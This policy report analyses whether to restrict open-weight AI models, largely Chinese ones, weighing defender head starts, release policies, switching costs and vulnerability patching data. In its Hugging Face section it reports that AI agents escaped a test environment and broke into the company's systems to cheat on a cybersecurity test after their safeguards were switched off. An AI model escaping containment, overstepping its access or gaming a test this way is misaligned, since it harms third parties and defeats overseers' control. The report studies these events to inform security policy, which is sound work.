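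Commey's baseline sets μ at 2.5, so defenders take 4.8 months on average. For a four-month window, μ + λ_S is 3.45 and τ is 1/3. The chance that either side finishes in time is 1 − e^(−1.15), or about 68%, and the chance that the defenders come first is 2.5/3.45, or about 72%. Their product is about 50%, so a four-month head start would help a typical defender only about half the time.

Other values give very different results:

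| Defenders' average time to deploy | Adversaries' average wait for a substitute | Window | Chance of a head start |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4.8 months | 12.6 months | 4 months | 50% |
| 4.8 months | 12.6 months | 12 months | 70% |
| 12 months | 12.6 months | 4 months | 25% |
| 4.8 months | 4 months | 4 months | 38% |
| 24 months | 3 months | 12 months | 11% |

The last row is Commey's example of a year-long window that is nearly worthless. Extending it wouldn't help much, because even with no time limit these defenders would finish first only one time in nine.

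An average of 4.8 months to find and fix a flaw seems reasonable for a well-run company. Landolt and colleagues use an industry figure of about 63 days for software companies to fix a known flaw, which would leave nearly three months to find it. Large organisations can be slower. Lbath and colleagues cite evidence that a patch for software on employees' computers can take more than six months to reach 90% of the machines. A hospital with old equipment might belong in the 12-month row or below it.

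*Does Frontier AI Strengthen Cyber Defense?* (Mosk, 2026) provides some evidence from a real early-access window. It found that large firms with early access to Mythos Preview more than doubled their disclosures of flaws relative to Chinese and Russian firms without it, while the share of their flaws that attackers exploited within a month fell by about two thirds. But Mosk could not observe whether users installed the patches, so the study measures only part of what μ covers.

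Landolt and colleagues calculate that Mythos Preview's developer should have restricted it to defenders for about 168 days. Some period of defender-only access was the best choice in 80% to 95% of their simulations, depending on the AI model. They estimated each AI model's capabilities using a panel of five simulated experts, all versions of GPT-5.1, so the exact length deserves little confidence.

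They also assume that the attacker stays one generation behind until the developer releases the new model. With Commey's baseline rate, an adversary would have a 35% chance of finding a substitute within 168 days. In practice, Zhipu published GLM-5.3 less than five months after the defenders' programme began, before a 168-day window would have ended. GLM-5.3 nearly matches Mythos Preview at writing exploits.

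A developer may restrict access to a model for a shorter or longer time than is best for everyone. Landolt and colleagues note that the developer bears the burden of delaying a release while others get much of the protection, so it may release too early. Commey adds that a closed service brings in revenue even if it protects nobody, which can lead a developer to restrict access for too long.

### Four ways to release a model

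Commey compares four policies. Under controlled access, the developer offers the model only through a hosted service or only to approved users. Under a defender-first window, selected defenders get the model before the developer publishes the weights with safeguards. Under the other two, the developer publishes the weights immediately, either with safeguards or with minimal restrictions.

Commey gives each policy a welfare score by adding up the discounted benefits of access, such as privacy, competition and local control, and subtracting the harm from attacks. Open releases also take a one-time deduction because nobody can recall the weights. The units are arbitrary, so only the differences between scores matter. Commey then varies 13 of the inputs together, using 2,048 combinations spread evenly over chosen ranges, and records which policy scores best in each.

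| Policy | Baseline score | Share of combinations in which it scores best |
|---|---|---|
| Defender-first window | −1.067 | 31.3% |
| Safeguarded open weights | −1.112 | 43.6% |
| Controlled access | −1.459 | 18.3% |
| Minimally restricted open weights | −1.955 | 6.8% |

The defender-first window performs best in the baseline, by a narrow margin. Its best length is 1.72 years, close to the two-year maximum Commey allowed, and Commey warns against treating that length as a recommendation.

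Each percentage in the last column is the share of combinations within the chosen ranges that favours a policy. It is not a probability, because nobody knows where in those ranges the real world lies. The shares also change with the ranges. Controlled access wins 7.7% of the combinations when Commey narrows the ranges and 32.3% when Commey widens them, just behind safeguarded open weights at 33.4%.

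Whether controlled access comes out ahead depends more on the amount of opportunistic misuse than on how quickly adversaries find substitutes. It comes out ahead in 2.5% of the combinations with the least opportunistic misuse and 38.2% of those with the most. The range is narrower for substitution, from 12.9% of the combinations in which adversaries find substitutes fastest to 25.3% of those in which they are slowest. The benefits of open access also matter a great deal, so two people who agree entirely about attackers could still disagree about release because one cares more about privacy or competition.

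In Commey's formulas, if every other input stays at its baseline, controlled access beats safeguarded open weights only when sophisticated adversaries need about three years to find a substitute. The measured lag of open models is a matter of months, so a three-year delay looks very unlikely for cyber capabilities.

But Commey's baseline also assumes that safeguards on open weights deter 62% of opportunistic misuse. If they deter less than about 42%, controlled access does better than safeguarded open weights, even if adversaries are as fast as the baseline assumes. For hacking, 62% looks too high, because altered copies of GLM-5.3 were online within days and GLM-5.2 wrote exploits with its safeguards in place. On this point, the evidence favours restriction more than the baseline does.

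Commey's model also assumes that adversaries and defenders find substitutes independently, but a new open release gives both groups the same substitute on the same day. They then differ mainly in how quickly they can put it to use. Commey tested such delays and found that, with the other inputs at the baseline, immediate safeguarded release beats the defender-first window only if defenders put the weights to use faster than sophisticated adversaries do. A small defender would find it harder than a state agency to quickly start using a model that needs 64 specialised chips.

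### A ban on weights that are already public

Commey's model needs adapting for an American ban on K3 or GLM-5.3, because attackers could still get the banned system abroad and would not have to find a comparable one. The figures that follow are not Commey's own.

λ_S therefore becomes very large. Suppose an attacker needs a week to find a copy abroad and get it running, which makes λ_S equal to 52. The attacker's discounted access is then about 2.84 years out of a possible 2.86. If compliant defenders still find substitutes at the baseline rate, they have 1.90. The attacker's lead is about 0.93 years, roughly five times what it was when the developer withheld the model. A ban at this stage can't create a useful defender-first window either. Even if it lasted forever, defenders who deploy at the baseline rate would finish before the attacker less than 5% of the time.

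Commey analyses an adversary that already has an adequate substitute, such as a foreign release. Restricting the model does not hinder that adversary, so controlled access is worthwhile only if the other misuse and lasting losses it prevents outweigh what defenders and other users lose. Nobody can recall published weights, with or without a ban, so a ban on them would prevent few lasting losses. It would have to be justified mainly by the opportunistic misuse it prevents.

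On the baseline values, a ban would do more harm than good even if it stopped every opportunistic attacker. Compliant users would lose benefits worth 0.26 a year and defensive value worth about 0.38 a year, a total of about 0.64. The opportunistic misuse that remains after safeguards does only 0.24 a year of harm.

That comparison overstates the ban's harm to defenders, however, because most compliant defenders could switch to a closed American model within days and would lose much less than someone with no substitute. If they lost only a tenth as much as in the baseline, the ban would do as much good as harm by stopping about 27% of opportunistic misuse. If safeguards on open weights deterred nobody, there would be more misuse to prevent, and the ban would need to stop only about 10% of it.

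If a quarter of opportunistic attackers lived in a country that imposed a ban, and half of those gave up, the ban would stop 12.5% of opportunistic attackers. These numbers are guesses, but the example illustrates that the case for a ban depends on how many attackers are both within its reach and easily discouraged. The case is weaker if defenders need open weights for work that closed services refuse to do, as happened when Hugging Face investigated a break-in in July. Uren (2026) cites that incident in *Knives Are Out for Open-Weight AI Models* to argue that an outright American ban makes little sense.

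Restriction looks better when λ_S is lower, as it is before a model is published if no other open model is as good, or when attackers depend on hosts that the government can regulate. The case for restriction would be strongest for a model that many casual attackers could use to do serious damage, if defenders already had something just as good.

Limits on chips are closer to Commey's original case than a ban is, because they delay a model that nobody has yet. They also delay defenders who were counting on the next open release, although defenders with access to closed American models can use the delay to fix their systems.

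### Six quantities nobody has measured

Commey lists six things that a government or developer would need to know before relying on a model like this:

1. How long sophisticated adversaries take to get an adequate substitute by any route, including theft. The lag between closed and open models on a benchmark is not the same thing, because an adversary may steal a model before an open one catches up or may need months to make use of the open one.
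2. How much time and money different defenders need to find a substitute that they can legally use. A bank and a volunteer programmer would give very different answers.
3. How long defenders take to turn access into working protection. An average would not be enough, since attackers can look for the slowest organisations.
4. How many attackers act only because a public release makes it easy, and how much harm they do.
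5. How much extra defensive work comes from letting many more people use a model, and whether a given capability is cheaper to turn into an attack or into protection.
6. How often closed services block legitimate security work, how long it takes to get an exception, and whether defenders can keep sensitive evidence on their own systems meanwhile.

The effect of a ban on published weights depends most on how many attackers are easily discouraged. Researchers can't get this number from benchmarks or lists of known attacks, because people who give up leave no record. They might best estimate it if a large hosting site withdrew a popular model, by counting how many of the model's users moved to another host and how many stopped using it.

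## Who pays when foreign open models are restricted

Restricting Chinese models would disadvantage law-abiding users even if it never stopped an attack. How much they would lose depends on what they use the models for and whether other tools could do the same work.

### Firms that build on Chinese models

Chinese models accounted for 41% of downloads from the leading open-model library in the year before the House committees reported, according to Bot Mutiny's *Airbnb, DoorDash, Cursor Use Chinese AI, House Says* (2026). Their share was 17.1% in the year to August 2025, according to an earlier count. The two counts may differ in method, and a download is weak evidence of use, since an engineer can try a model once and delete it.

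Surveys come closer to measuring use. Y Combinator, which invests in start-ups, surveyed founders in its network, and nearly half of the respondents used open-weight models to power their products, according to an article from the Atlantic Council, a Washington think tank. In Mozilla's developer survey, 79% of respondents used open models and 71% used closed ones, while 29% used only open models. These figures cover open models from every country, so a restriction on Chinese models would affect a smaller share.

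Developers who use both open and closed models already have a closed supplier, which should make switching easier. Some use of open models is also experimental, and a firm loses little by abandoning an experiment. Mozilla found that open models reach production 12 percentage points less often than closed ones.

The House inquiry gives the most detailed evidence about individual firms. IANS's *US lawmakers warn of dependence on Chinese AI* (2026) reports that Airbnb runs customised Qwen models on servers in the United States. One powers an assistant that handles about 80,000 exchanges with guests and hosts a day, and another summarises roughly 250,000 support cases and calls a day.

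DoorDash told the committees that it had deployed 25 Chinese model families that each cost at least $5,000 to run. It would need up to six months to replace one model embedded in a larger system, but could switch to other models for most of its other uses almost immediately. Neither company had paid a Chinese developer anything, so firms' spending on Chinese suppliers is a poor measure of how much they use the models.

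Anysphere would find switching harder because it built Composer 2, its main coding model, on Kimi. To replace Kimi, it would have to repeat its own training on a new base model and test the product again. The company said Composer 2 performed comparably to the top American models at a fraction of the cost, according to Semafor's *House committees probe Cursor parent, Airbnb over Chinese AI*.

A start-up has fewer engineers to spare for such work but also less to move. In 2025 the venture capitalist Chamath Palihapitiya said he had moved his company's work from Amazon's Bedrock service to Kimi K2 (The Wire China, *Cheap and Open Source Chinese AI Models Are Taking Off*, 2025). A company that made that switch could probably switch back.

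### The price of switching to a closed model

Chinese models have a reputation for being cheap, but some closed models are now cheap too. Artificial Analysis (2026), a company that tests AI models, runs each model through a set of tasks and records its score and the cost of running it. The company introduced a new version of its index in October, but the costs of the two Chinese models below come from earlier versions with different tasks (Artificial Analysis, *Kimi K3.1 Pro* and *GLM-5.3 (max)*).

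| Model | Weights | Score, October index | Cost per task |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 5.5 | closed | 58 | $10.04 |
| GPT-6 Astra | closed | 57 | $6.24 |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | closed | 55 | $1.27 |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro | open | 46 | $2.11 (earlier version) |
| GLM-5.3 | open | 32 | $0.68 (earlier version) |

송 (2026), writing for the South Korean news site Wikitree, reported that Opus 5.5 cost about $5.90 per task on the earlier version, 2.8 times as much as K3.1 Pro. On the October version, Opus 5.5 cost about 1.7 times as much as it had on the earlier one. If K3.1 Pro's cost rose by the same factor, it would be about $3.60 per task, nearly three times as much as GPT-6.1 Sol, which scores nine points higher. This rough estimate suggests that a firm renting K3.1 Pro as a hosted service might save money by switching to an American closed model.

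The comparison is less helpful for a firm like Airbnb, which runs its own customised models on fairly simple work. A small model can summarise a support call, and paying for a better one may gain the firm nothing. If a replacement cost one cent more for each of Airbnb's 330,000 daily exchanges and summaries, the firm would pay about $1.2 million more a year. The one cent is a guess. Airbnb could afford the increase, but a start-up with similar traffic and little revenue might not.

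Firms with harder tasks could get better results by switching to closed models. The best closed model led the best open one by three points on the previous version of the index and by twelve on the October version, which has harder coding and science tasks.

Today's prices also reflect competition from Chinese models. If a restriction removed those models from the American market, closed-model companies would have less reason to keep prices low on their cheaper models. American open models would still offer some competition, and nobody knows how far prices would rise.

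### Hosting companies and firms that customise models

Hosting companies earn money from Chinese models without having paid to train them. In August 2026 eight of the ten models that handled the most text on OpenRouter were open-weight, and seven of those were Chinese, according to Mozilla. That month DeepSeek also overtook Google in number of requests, after Google had led for 51 weeks. OpenRouter's figures cover only its own marketplace, whose customers are unusually willing to switch models, so they probably overstate the Chinese share of all AI use.

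Chinese developers can't always meet demand. Scientific American reported that Moonshot stopped accepting new subscriptions three days after it unveiled K3 because it had run out of computing capacity. Once the weights were public, other companies could sell access to K3 to customers Moonshot couldn't serve.

Under a restriction, an American host would keep its chips and could run other models on them, but it would lose the customers who moved to a foreign host or to a closed model that only its developer sells.

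Nathan Lambert expects a ban to demolish the American businesses that host open models, fine-tune them and build products on them, because he thinks they depend on the steady arrival of better open models. "Demolish" may be too strong, since some of these businesses may be able to train their own replacements. Thinking Machines Lab, an American start-up, released a tool in 2025 for customising open models, including eight versions of Qwen, and has since published open models of its own. But The Wire China put the company's value at $12 billion, and most firms that customise models can't afford to train a replacement.

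### Researchers

Scientists also use Chinese models, though less widely outside China than the totals suggest. *Who Uses Open-Weight Models?* (Dunivin, 2026) searched 21 million scientific articles and found 157,446 whose authors had used a language model in their research between January 2023 and June 2026. The software that separated real use from passing mentions was correct about 89% of the time.

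Some papers used only one family of models, which suggests that the researchers chose it as their main tool. In the first half of 2026, 44.0% of these papers used an open-weight family, and 22.0% used Qwen. Chinese models made up 60.5% of the open-weight use, so about 27% of all the single-family papers used a Chinese open-weight family (0.440 × 0.605 ≈ 0.27).

Most of this use is in China. After adjusting for other differences between the papers, Dunivin estimated that 37.1% of those with authors at Chinese institutions used a Chinese open model, compared with 9.2% of those with no visible link to China. An American restriction would therefore affect at most about one in eleven papers of this kind outside China, and Chinese scientists would keep using the models.

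Scientists who compare models would lose more. Of the papers that used several model families, 62.1% included Qwen, almost as many as included OpenAI's GPT models (64.6%). A laboratory that could not run Qwen could not include it in comparisons. Unless the rule exempted security research, the laboratory also could not check Qwen for the hidden behaviour that worries the House committees.

Losing continuity is a bigger problem for these researchers than money. A scientist can archive an open model and rerun an experiment on the same weights years later, but a company can withdraw a closed model at any time. Someone who has spent two years on experiments with Qwen could switch to Google's Gemma or OpenAI's gpt-oss, but would have to repeat the earlier experiments to make the results comparable.

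### Security teams and the Hugging Face break-in

Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) describes how closed models refused to help the company investigate a break-in in July 2026.

The attack started with a malicious dataset. Two weaknesses in the software that processes uploaded datasets let the intruder, an autonomous AI agent, run code on one of the company's machines. The agent gained wider control of the machine, collected passwords and access keys, and moved through several internal computer clusters over a weekend. It carried out many thousands of actions from a swarm of disposable computing environments.

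Hugging Face's AI-assisted monitoring detected the break-in. Staff then had to work out what the agent had done from a log of more than 17,000 events. They first sent the log to leading closed models through the providers' commercial services. The providers' safeguards blocked the requests because the log contained real attack commands and exploit code, and the safeguards could not distinguish an investigator from an attacker.

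The staff turned to Zhipu's GLM-5.2, which they ran on their own servers. With its help they reconstructed the order of events, identified the credentials that the agent had touched and separated real damage from decoys. The work took hours, whereas Hugging Face says it would usually take days. None of the attacker's data, or the credentials it referred to, left the company's systems.

Hugging Face did not know at first that OpenAI models had powered the agent. According to Uren, the models had escaped from a test environment and broken into Hugging Face to cheat on a cybersecurity test, for which OpenAI had switched off their safeguards. Nobody had set out to harm Hugging Face, so this was an accident, not misuse.

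The incident is good evidence that safeguards on closed models can delay legitimate defenders in an emergency, and that a capable model running on their own machines can let them resume work. It doesn't show that the model had to be GLM-5.2. An American or European open model might have analyzed the log just as well, as might a closed model whose provider had lifted the safeguards for known investigators. Commey notes in *Who Does Withholding Delay?* that a model that can replace another for finding flaws may not be able to replace it for reconstructing an incident.

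It is also unclear how much longer the investigation would have taken without a Chinese model, because Hugging Face only compared it with how long such investigations usually take. To find out, researchers could give the same log to four similar teams, with one using GLM-5.2, one an American open model, one a closed model without the safeguards, and one no model. They would record how long each team took, which events it missed and how many decoys it mistook for damage.

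Hugging Face's business depends on open models, so it had a reason to publicise the story. But it also wrote that the incident was not an argument against safety measures on hosted models. It advised other companies to choose and test a model they can run themselves before they need it. A security team with a few weeks' notice of a restriction could prepare an American model instead, but a team that learned of the restriction during an attack would struggle to do so in time.

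The House committees accept part of this argument. The Select Committee on the CCP's *House Committees Investigate DoorDash's Use of Chinese AI* calls for a national strategy so that American companies and cyber defenders do not have to choose between Chinese models and American ones that are expensive or restricted.

### Users in countries that follow American rules

American restrictions would also affect people abroad, either because they use an American host or because their own government adopts similar rules. A German manufacturer that stopped using Qwen would face much the same engineering work as DoorDash, but its access to alternatives would be less secure. The Commerce Department's June directive left users without Fable 5 for more than two weeks, while a company that had downloaded Qwen would have been unaffected.

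Europe's own open models are not yet full replacements. Amazon (2026) reports that France's Mistral Large 4 solved 59.1% of the tasks in DeepSWE, a software engineering test, while K3.1 Pro solved 77.9%. European firms could fall back on American open models. The US government can't recall those once they are released either, but it could stop European firms from getting the next version.

Companies in countries that ignored the restriction could still use every model. In a letter on 22 July, Y Combinator and 178 other founders and companies called denying start-ups access to Chinese models a "tax on intelligence" that their foreign competitors would not face. The Chinese military would also keep its access. According to IANS, the House committees found a July tender for a Chinese army cyber training facility that required DeepSeek's model.

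### Who would gain

Companies that sell closed models would gain customers, and their critics suspect this is why some of them complain about Chinese models. Lambert calls the campaign against distillation "regulatory capture", meaning that a company shapes the rules to protect itself from competitors. He directs the charge mainly at Anthropic, which he says would gain a great deal of economic security if the government banned the Chinese developers Anthropic has accused. Uren cites an Axios report in which an unnamed source close to the Trump administration said that leading labs or their allies lobby for a ban on open-weight models every three to five months.

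Anthropic has publicly opposed a blanket ban on open weights, but as Lambert points out, it would profit from slower Chinese competitors even without one. He also argues that Anthropic's demands on distillation amount to a ban, because products built on Chinese models need the models to keep improving. That goes too far, since firms could keep using the models they already have, and nobody knows how much Chinese progress depends on distillation.

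Anthropic's commercial motive doesn't make its evidence wrong. American and Japanese government testers, who don't sell competing models, also found that GLM-5.3 was unusually capable at cyberattack. The motive is a better reason to doubt Anthropic's judgement about whether a restriction is worth its cost, because other companies would pay most of it.

OpenAI's position is less clear. Dean Ball, its head of strategic futures and a former Trump administration official, wrote in July that a world dominated by open-weight models could end in "full AI communism", with the state providing AI as a public good. He called this a "dystopian hellscape" and expected the administration to try to reduce the use of open models. He later said he was not urging the government to discourage Chinese AI. He also thought distillation could not account for K3's performance, which weakens one of the main arguments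 for punishing Moonshot.

OpenAI itself signed *Open Weights and American AI Leadership*, a 24 July industry letter against broad restrictions. NVIDIA's copy of the letter lists the 25 original signatories, including Meta, Microsoft, Hugging Face and the security company CrowdStrike. Willison (2026), in *Open letters about AI development*, counted 235 signatories by 2 August, including Amazon and, as a later addition, OpenAI.

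The letter argues that open weights strengthen competition and that relying only on closed models is not inherently safe. In the version on Microsoft's website, the signatories accept that unlawful extraction from closed models is a legitimate concern. They want targeted legal and commercial measures against it but oppose sweeping restrictions on the techniques involved. OpenAI could therefore sign the letter and keep blocking distillers from its own service.

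The signatories have commercial interests too. Nvidia sells the chips that open models run on, and Microsoft and Amazon rent out computers to run them. Replit, which makes coding tools, also signed. Its president, Michele Catasta, warned in Fortune's *Top AI companies say they want Chinese models to stay available* (2026) that a ban would set an awful precedent. In *Open models, narrow interests, hard questions*, Artzi (2026) described the whole debate over open models as extremely opportunistic, and the signatories' commercial interests are consistent with that description.

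Reflection AI, an American developer of open models, also signed, even though a ban on Chinese ones would remove its strongest competitors. It may have feared that rules written for Moonshot would soon apply to its own releases.

### The Huawei comparison

The House committees argue that waiting would cost more than acting now. In their foreword, the chairmen compare Chinese AI models with network equipment from Huawei and ZTE. The House intelligence committee warned in 2012 that this equipment threatened American networks, but phone companies, mostly small and rural ones, kept buying it because it was affordable and it worked. Congress later had to fund a $5 billion programme to remove and replace it. The chairmen see the same pattern in cheap drones from the Chinese company DJI, which police forces, farmers and power companies were already using widely when the government restricted new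 foreign drone models in December 2025.

The argument deserves weight because a model becomes harder to replace as more products depend on it. DoorDash would need up to six months to replace one embedded model. A company with ten such models, each connected to other systems, could need years. Renamed models are also hard to trace, as the chairmen of the House Homeland Security Committee and the Select Committee warn. Anysphere's customers did not learn that Composer 2 was based on Kimi until an independent developer worked it out.

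But once a company has found a Chinese model in its systems, it can usually replace it more cheaply than a phone company can replace a radio on a tower, because the change takes no physical work. DoorDash could change most of its models almost at once. Downloaded weights also keep working if the developer stops supporting them, though users still depend on the developer for new versions. If Moonshot raised its fees or Beijing stopped exports, firms could keep the model they had, but it would fall behind their competitors' models within months.

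The comparison supports cheap precautions more than a ban. The committees propose an "AI bill of materials", a list of the models inside a product, which would help buyers find Chinese models before they spread further. Firms could also test a replacement in advance, so that a later switch would take only weeks. Attackers could still use Chinese models if firms took these precautions, just as they could if American companies removed every Chinese model.

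### American open models as replacements

The costs would be lower if American developers offered equally good open models. The House committees listed this first among their recommendations, under the heading "Build the American Alternative". When they reported in November, the top American open model was tenth in the ranking they used, behind six Chinese models.

Amazon released Ergo on 1 December, eleven days later. Ergo has 1.1 trillion weights, and customers can download it from Hugging Face, customise it and run it on their own hardware (Millward, 2026, *AWS Launches Amazon Ergo As Partners See Open-Weight AI Opportunity*). In Amazon's comparison on nine public benchmarks, Ergo lost to K3.1 Pro on eight and beat GLM-5.3 on eight.

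| Benchmark | Ergo | Kimi K3.1 Pro | GLM-5.3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSWE (software engineering) | 74.2 | 77.9 | 69.5 |
| FrontierSWE v2 (harder software engineering) | 31.5 | 29.3 | 30.2 |
| Terminal-Bench 4.0 (command-line tasks) | 46.2 | 63.3 | 36.9 |
| Terminal-Bench Science (research tasks) | 21.3 | 35.7 | 5.7 |
| AutomationBench (office automation) | 70.0 | 73.3 | 62.2 |

Ergo also beat every other open model on Amazon's three internal tests, but outsiders can't repeat those tests, which reflect the company's own work. An outside ranking of models on multi-step tasks put Ergo first among American open models, fourth among all open models and 32nd overall, according to EconoTimes' *Amazon’s Ergo Tops U.S. Open-Weight Agent Rankings at 1,108* (2026).

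A firm that moved from K3.1 Pro to Ergo in early December would give up 82 days of progress (175 − 93), by Raschka's count of the lag in general ability.

A company that switched from a Chinese open model to Amazon's Ergo would probably not pay more. Ergo costs $1 per million input tokens and $3 per million output tokens on Amazon's Bedrock service, according to *Amazon Unveils Ergo, Its First Open-Weights AI Model for Coding Agents* (Faisal, 2026). K3.1 Pro costs $2 and $10, and GLM-5.3 costs $1.40 and $4.40. The saving per finished task may be much smaller. In Amazon's internal coding test, Ergo cost $1.41 per task and K3.1 Pro cost $1.58.

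Ergo would suit some users better than others. Anysphere could try it as a base for a coding model. A researcher who runs a small version of Qwen on one machine could not run Ergo's 1.1 trillion weights and would need something like Gemma. Security teams that want to host Ergo themselves may have trouble at first, because Amazon optimised it for its own chips. Slashdot's *Amazon Releases Its First Open-Weight Model 'Ergo'* (2026) quotes TechCrunch as saying it was unclear how easy self-hosting would be.

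A strong American open model would carry the same misuse risk as a Chinese one. An attacker in Minsk could download it, remove its safeguards and run it privately. Amazon could not recall it, just as Moonshot could not recall K3. Amazon's comparison includes no benchmark for exploit writing, so Ergo's scores don't show how useful it would be to that attacker.

If Congress banned Chinese models and funded an equally capable American one, the country would depend less on China and be less exposed to hidden behaviour in models. But attackers could use the American model in place of any they lost to the ban. For reducing misuse, the main advantage of an American developer is that US authorities can intervene before a model is published. They could ask Amazon to let them test Ergo's successor before anyone downloads it, and Congress could give them the power to delay its release.

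## Fixing vulnerabilities before open models catch up

An attacker can't exploit a flaw that the victim has already fixed, whether the attacker's model comes from Amazon or Zhipu. The lag between closed and open models gives defenders a few months to use the stronger closed models first. How much this head start protects them depends mostly on the work done after a model finds a flaw, and people still do much of that work.

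### From a flaw to a patched machine

Models also report flaws that don't exist, so someone has to check that the flaw is real and then tell whoever maintains the software. The maintainer writes a patch, tests that it doesn't break anything else and releases it. Everyone who runs the software then has to install the patch.

The best data on the early steps comes from Project Glasswing, through which Anthropic has given selected defenders access to Mythos Preview since 7 April 2026. Anthropic also used the model to scan more than 1,000 open-source projects. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) gives the results up to 22 May for flaws the model rated high or critical. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Dashboard Lists 37,966 Vulnerability Candidates, 6,009 Confirmed Valid* (2026) gives results up to 2 November for flaws of every severity.

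| Stage | Flaws the model rated serious, 22 May | All flaws, 2 November |
|---|---|---|
| Candidates from the model | 6,202 | 37,966 |
| Checked by people | 1,752 | 6,376 |
| Confirmed as real | 1,587 | 6,009 |
| Reported to maintainers | 530 | 5,087 |
| Fixed | 75 | 217 or 629 |

The columns cover different sets of flaws, so they don't show a trend. In both, most candidates were still waiting for a person to check them. Reviewers checked 1,368 candidates between 26 August and 2 November, or about 20 a day. At that rate, checking the remaining 31,590 would take more than four years, even if the model found nothing new.

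Anthropic reports that 94.2% of the candidates people had checked were real flaws. In VulnCheck's *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026), the security researcher Patrick Garrity doubts this rate, which rose even as Anthropic withdrew findings and marked others as duplicates. Confirmed flaws also grew by 1,433 after 26 August, although reviewers had checked only 1,368 more candidates, so Anthropic must have reclassified some earlier ones.

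The number of fixes is also uncertain. On 2 November, Anthropic's public ledger listed 217 of 5,087 reported flaws as fixed. On 30 November, EconoTimes' *Anthropic Says It Fixed More Than 18,000 Internal Security Issues* (2026) put the number at 629, out of the same total. Anthropic had warned in May that it was probably missing some patches, because maintainers don't always announce them. Even by the higher count, maintainers had fixed only about one in eight reported flaws.

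Schneier (2026), in *Anthropic’s Project Glasswing Update*, found the low number of patches "weird" and objected that Anthropic was withholding the details. Anthropic has a good reason to keep unpatched flaws secret, but the secrecy prevents outsiders from checking most of its numbers. Most of the 5,087 flaws had also probably reached maintainers less than two months before the November count, because the ledger listed only 2,096 as reported and not yet fixed in early September, according to Garrity (2026), in *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In*.

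### The load on maintainers

Volunteers maintain much of the world's open-source software. By May several had told Anthropic that they were badly short of capacity, and some had asked it to send reports more slowly. A serious flaw took two weeks to patch on average. The 5,087 flaws came from 680 projects, or about 7.5 each. A maintainer who fixed that many one at a time, at two weeks each, would need about 15 weeks, which is most of a four-month lag. Minor flaws may take less time, but some projects will have received many more reports than average.

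Anthropic's response to its own backlog of findings could add to the maintainers' backlog. In October it launched OSS Scanner, which sends a model's findings to projects that sign up, without human review, because the company could not check them fast enough (*Launching an opt-in vulnerability-finding service for open-source software*, 2026). VulnCheck looked at 34 published reports on curl, a widely used program for transferring data. The maintainers had assessed 25 of them, deciding that 19 were not vulnerabilities and that six were low in severity. Curl may be unusual, since people have been searching its code for vulnerabilities for years.

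Anthropic's *OSS Scanner* page recommends the service to projects that can already keep up with verified reports of serious flaws. That is sensible, but it leaves out the projects with the fewest people available to fix them.

Companies that own their code can move much faster because they don't have to persuade a volunteer that a flaw is real or wait until one has time to fix it. Mozilla found and fixed 271 vulnerabilities in one version of its Firefox browser while testing Mythos Preview. Business customers of Claude Security, a scanning tool that uses Anthropic's public models, patched more than 2,100 flaws in the tool's first three weeks.

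### Installing the patch

Verizon's annual study of data breaches has some of the best figures on how organisations install security fixes. It examined how more than 13,000 organisations handled flaws that the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) lists as known to have been exploited by attackers. CyberScoop reported that organisations fully fixed 26% of these flaws in 2025, down from 38% the year before. The median time to a full fix rose from 32 days to 43.

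Attackers can therefore do a lot of damage with old flaws. Tenable's *Key findings from the Verizon DBIR 2026* (2026) reports that attackers got in by exploiting flaws in 31% of the breaches Verizon studied, more than by any other method. Verizon's researchers blamed the rise in such breaches more on slow patching than on AI, according to CPO Magazine's *Verizon 2026 DBIR*. VulnCheck found that attackers had used only two of the 442 publicly catalogued flaws credited to Anthropic. Some of those flaws are too recent for attackers to have made much use of them, but criminals who can still get in through older flaws have little need for new ones.

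Some systems can't be patched quickly, or at all. A water company may have to stop its pumps to update the computers that control them, and the maker of an old hospital scanner may have stopped issuing patches. A flaw in a shared technical standard is also slow to fix, because the makers of all the affected products first have to agree on a change.

### What a four-month lag is worth

Suppose a closed model finds a flaw on the day defenders get access to it, and an open model able to find and exploit the same flaw appears 120 days later. Checking and reporting the flaw takes 30 days, which is a guess. The maintainer then takes 14 days to write a patch, the average for serious flaws in Anthropic's May figures. That leaves users 76 days to install the patch before the open model appears.

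Assume first that every organisation installs the patch eventually. Half do so within 43 days, half of the rest within another 43, and so on. The share still exposed when the open model arrives is:

0.5^(76/43) ≈ 0.29

This is optimistic, because Verizon's 43 days presumably describe only the flaws that organisations did fix, and organisations left most flaws at least partly unfixed. If only 26% of organisations ever patch all their machines, and they do so at the same speed, about 18% will have finished by day 120 (0.26 × 0.71 ≈ 0.18). The other 82% will still have at least one exposed machine.

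| Days to check and report | Days to write the patch | Lag in days | Still exposed if everyone patches eventually | Still exposed if only 26% ever finish |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 14 | 14 | 120 | 23% | 80% |
| 30 | 14 | 120 | 29% | 82% |
| 60 | 14 | 120 | 48% | 86% |
| 30 | 90 | 120 | 100% | 100% |
| 30 | 14 | 240 | 4% | 75% |

In the last row, the lag is twice as long. If everyone patches eventually, the extra four months reduce the share still exposed from 29% to 4%. If most organisations never finish patching, the share falls only from 82% to 75%. Limits on chips and other measures that delay open models could therefore help organisations that patch slowly a lot, but do very little for those that don't patch.

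The last column overstates the danger, because an organisation counts as exposed if it has missed a single machine, even if an attacker can't reach it. Software that updates itself, such as a browser, will also do much better than the table shows. In the example, though, the model finds the flaw on the first day. If it finds a flaw in the third month, a patch has almost no chance of reaching users in time.

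### Programmes that give defenders a head start

Project Glasswing's initial group of about 50 partners found more than 10,000 serious flaws in their own software in the first month. Cloudflare, which carries a large share of web traffic, found 400 of them. Anthropic did not give a total for how many the partners had fixed.

On 2 June Anthropic added about 150 organisations in more than 15 countries to Project Glasswing, including providers of power, water and healthcare. Its *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) predicted that many other developers would have comparable models within 6 to 12 months. Zhipu published GLM-5.3's weights less than three months later. In Anthropic's test, GLM-5.3 built 50 complete exploits and Mythos Preview built 56, according to the Spanish-language article *GLM-5.3: ¿tan peligroso como advirtió Anthropic?*. The power and water companies probably patch more slowly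 than software firms, yet they had a shorter head start than the organisations that joined earlier.

The ledger gives a rough idea of how much open-source software defenders had secured by 8 September, less than two weeks after the weights came out. It showed 202 fixes and 26,153 candidates. The new model was also useful to defenders. Zhipu released it alongside OpenVuln, a service that uses GLM-5.3 to scan code for flaws (*The Powerful Chinese Model Experts Warned About-and Waited for-Is Here* (2026)), so organisations that Anthropic had not selected could now look for their own flaws with a similar tool.

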